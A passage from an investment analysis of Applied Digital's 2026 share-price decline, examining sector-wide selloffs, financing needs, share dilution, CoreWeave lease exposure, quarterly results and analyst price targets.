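On 5 October the companies' shares fell together even though, as Moadel noted, the wider market rose. Applied Digital's shares fell despite the company having just brought 75 MW online. Three days later, they held steady after its results while the miners' shares dropped. Company news could therefore affect share prices for a day, but sector-wide moves mattered more over the whole period.

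Cipher fell to a yearly low of $5.44 on 20 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cipher Digital Breaks to a New Yearly Low at $5.44* (2026). The one-year price chart on the same page runs up to about $29, so Cipher seems to have fallen around 80% from its high. By then, Applied Digital had fallen about 76% from its June close. This suggests that much of Applied Digital's earlier fall was also sector-wide, though the two companies may have peaked at different times.

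Data center shares dropped after Democrats won the congressional elections in early November, because investors feared tighter regulation of AI, according to a Reuters report that Scott cites. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could delay or cancel around 30% of the US capacity due in 2028. On 5 November the S&P 500 fell about 4%, and Applied Digital was down 12% that afternoon. Two weeks later, a headline listed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Digital (APLD) Stock Falls 12.8% Today* (2026) attributed another fall in AI shares to disappointing earnings from cloud companies.

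Weak cloud earnings raise doubts about whether Applied Digital's tenants will keep leasing new space. A construction pause would delay its buildings due in 2028, but it would also make finished buildings scarcer, and the company will have several by then.

### The funding gap, new shares and CoreWeave

On 2 November Cummins told CNBC that about 800 MW still needed financing over the next 12 months. Within a day the shares closed up 9.7%, in a general rise for the sector, and they fell sharply only after the elections. The figure shouldn't have surprised anyone who followed the company, since the three campuses leased to the same hyperscaler total 810 MW. Prior and other writers nonetheless treated it as a shock to investors.

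The funding gap still matters because debt magnifies the effect on the share price of any change in how investors value the business. On 7 October the common shares were worth $7.1 billion. Debt less cash was $3.5 billion at the end of August, and Macquarie's preferred equity was about $1.8 billion in May, so investors were valuing the whole business at roughly $12.4 billion. By 23 November the common shares had fallen 41%, to $4.2 billion. If net debt and the preferred equity were unchanged, investors had cut their valuation of the whole business by only 23%.

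Interest rates had a similar effect. Base rent for June to August was less than the quarter's interest, and how much of the later rent shareholders keep depends on the next round of borrowing. Scott reports that investors were still focused on this question even after the November lease.

#### How much the share count explains

Another common complaint is that Applied Digital keeps issuing shares. *I'm Treating Applied Digital Like a Long-Term Call Option* (Sirois, 2026) puts the increase at 45%, from 201 million to 292 million shares. The lower number appears, from StatMuse's quarterly figures, to be an average for the quarter to May 2025. Equibles lists 224.9 million shares at the end of that quarter. Its *APLD · Applied Digital Corp. · Financials* lists 302.4 million in October 2026, so the like-for-like increase is 34%.

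Applied Digital issued most of the new shares before the Delta Forge 1 lease. The share count reached 285.4 million in February 2026 and has risen only about 6% since, so dilution explains very little of the 73% fall in the share price from its June high. The company also seems to have received a decent price for the earlier shares. Its paid-in capital rose by about $1.2 billion as it added 60.5 million shares, or roughly $20 a share. That estimate is imprecise because paid-in capital also includes items such as share awards and warrants, but it is well above the November share price.

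Future dilution is a bigger worry. Based on JPMorgan's estimate, about $1.9 billion for the three unfunded campuses would have to come from equity. Raising that by selling common shares at $12.22 would take about 155 million new shares, increasing the share count by about half. At June's price of $48, it would have taken about 40 million. Macquarie could supply the money instead.

#### What CoreWeave could cost shareholders

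CoreWeave expected interest of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in the last quarter of 2026, and its bonds traded at prices that implied a serious risk of default. By the method used in the table for Delta Forge 1, CoreWeave's leases at Polaris Forge 1 are worth about $5.6 billion at an 8% discount rate. Subtracting the $3.94 billion of notes on those buildings leaves about $1.7 billion for Macquarie and Applied Digital's shareholders.

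That is a large sum for a company worth $4.2 billion, and it justifies some of the concern. But the company had lost more than $10 billion of market value since June, so even losing all of CoreWeave's rent would explain only a small part of the fall. CoreWeave's troubles may have done more harm as a sign of weak demand. If one of the best-known buyers of AI capacity can't earn enough to cover its borrowing, investors will expect fewer new leases and lower rents everywhere.

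### The case for the shares

Optimists could point to the results for June to August 2026. 24/7 Wall St. reported revenue of $341.9 million, compared with the $125 million analysts had expected, and an adjusted loss of one cent a share, compared with an expected 30 cents. Pawar (2026), in *Applied Digital Corporation Q1 FY2027 Earnings*, puts revenue growth at 322%, while other reports give 432%. The higher figure is based on the $64.2 million that Applied Digital originally reported for the same quarter of 2025, and the lower one on a revised $80.9 million, which probably includes the cloud unit the company was then trying to sell.

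| June to August 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total revenue | $341.9 million |
| Tenant fit-out | $183.5 million |
| Base rent | $65.8 million |
| NOI from base rent | $58.8 million, or 89% of it |
| Adjusted EBITDA | $64.4 million |
| Loss to common shareholders, continuing operations | $221.0 million |

Adjusted EBITDA is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation, amortization and some other costs. Applied Digital's was $0.5 million a year earlier.

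Fit-out accounts for most of the revenue surprise, which makes it less impressive than it looks. At the margin Applied Digital earned on fit-out in fiscal 2026, $183.5 million of that work would earn a profit of only about $8 million before overheads. Scott attributes $67.5 million of the loss to a non-cash investment charge and $41.3 million to one-off share awards. Without those two items, the loss would still have been about $112 million. The shares rose about 3% in the evening after the results and finished the next day up 0.2%.

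The company's plans are a better argument for the shares. Scott reported that management expected to put more than 600 MW into service over the next 12 months, compared with 250 MW over the past 12. At the average rent in the signed leases, that would add about $1 billion a year in rent. Management also expected to lease about 250 MW of expansion space by the end of 2026, at rents more than 15% higher than before. The November lease covered 150 MW of that at a 20% higher average rent, so the rent forecast has held up so far.

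Sirois, who owns Applied Digital shares and buys more whenever they drop, compares them to a long-term call option, which can pay many times its cost or expire worthless. Sirois argues that tenants have committed to pay $36 billion, or more than $41 billion with the November lease, to a company worth $4.2 billion. Sirois also prefers owning Applied Digital, the landlord, to owning CoreWeave, which has about three times as much debt relative to equity.

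Comparing market value with contracted revenue makes the shares look much cheaper than they are, since most of the rent goes to construction, interest and running costs. A fairer benchmark is the roughly $2 billion by which the June leases exceed a 7% return on the buildings' cost, plus the $1.6 billion of common shareholders' equity on the February balance sheet. The total, $3.6 billion or somewhat more with the November lease, is close to the market value in late November. If every tenant used every renewal option, the total would be about $10 billion higher.

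By this rough measure, the June price of nearly $15 billion made sense only if almost every tenant stayed for 30 years or the company signed many additional profitable leases. By November, investors were paying for little beyond the base terms. The shares could still be too expensive, because the calculation leaves out tax, Macquarie's share and head-office costs.

Analysts set widely different price targets for the shares. In late September, nine analysts' targets averaged $60.07, more than twice the share price, and ranged from $22 to $83. Seven of the nine recommended buying and none recommended selling. Lucid Capital cut its target from $83 to $40 on the day of the November lease. Roth Capital cut its target from $35 to $28 the next day, although it praised the new lease's rent. Needham and JonesTrading kept theirs at $70.

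Lucid's reduced price target was still more than three times the closing price on 24 November. At that target, the company would be worth about six times the revenue analysts expect for fiscal 2028, so the target depends mainly on Applied Digital opening its buildings and collecting rent on time. Analysts expect the company to keep making losses through fiscal 2029.
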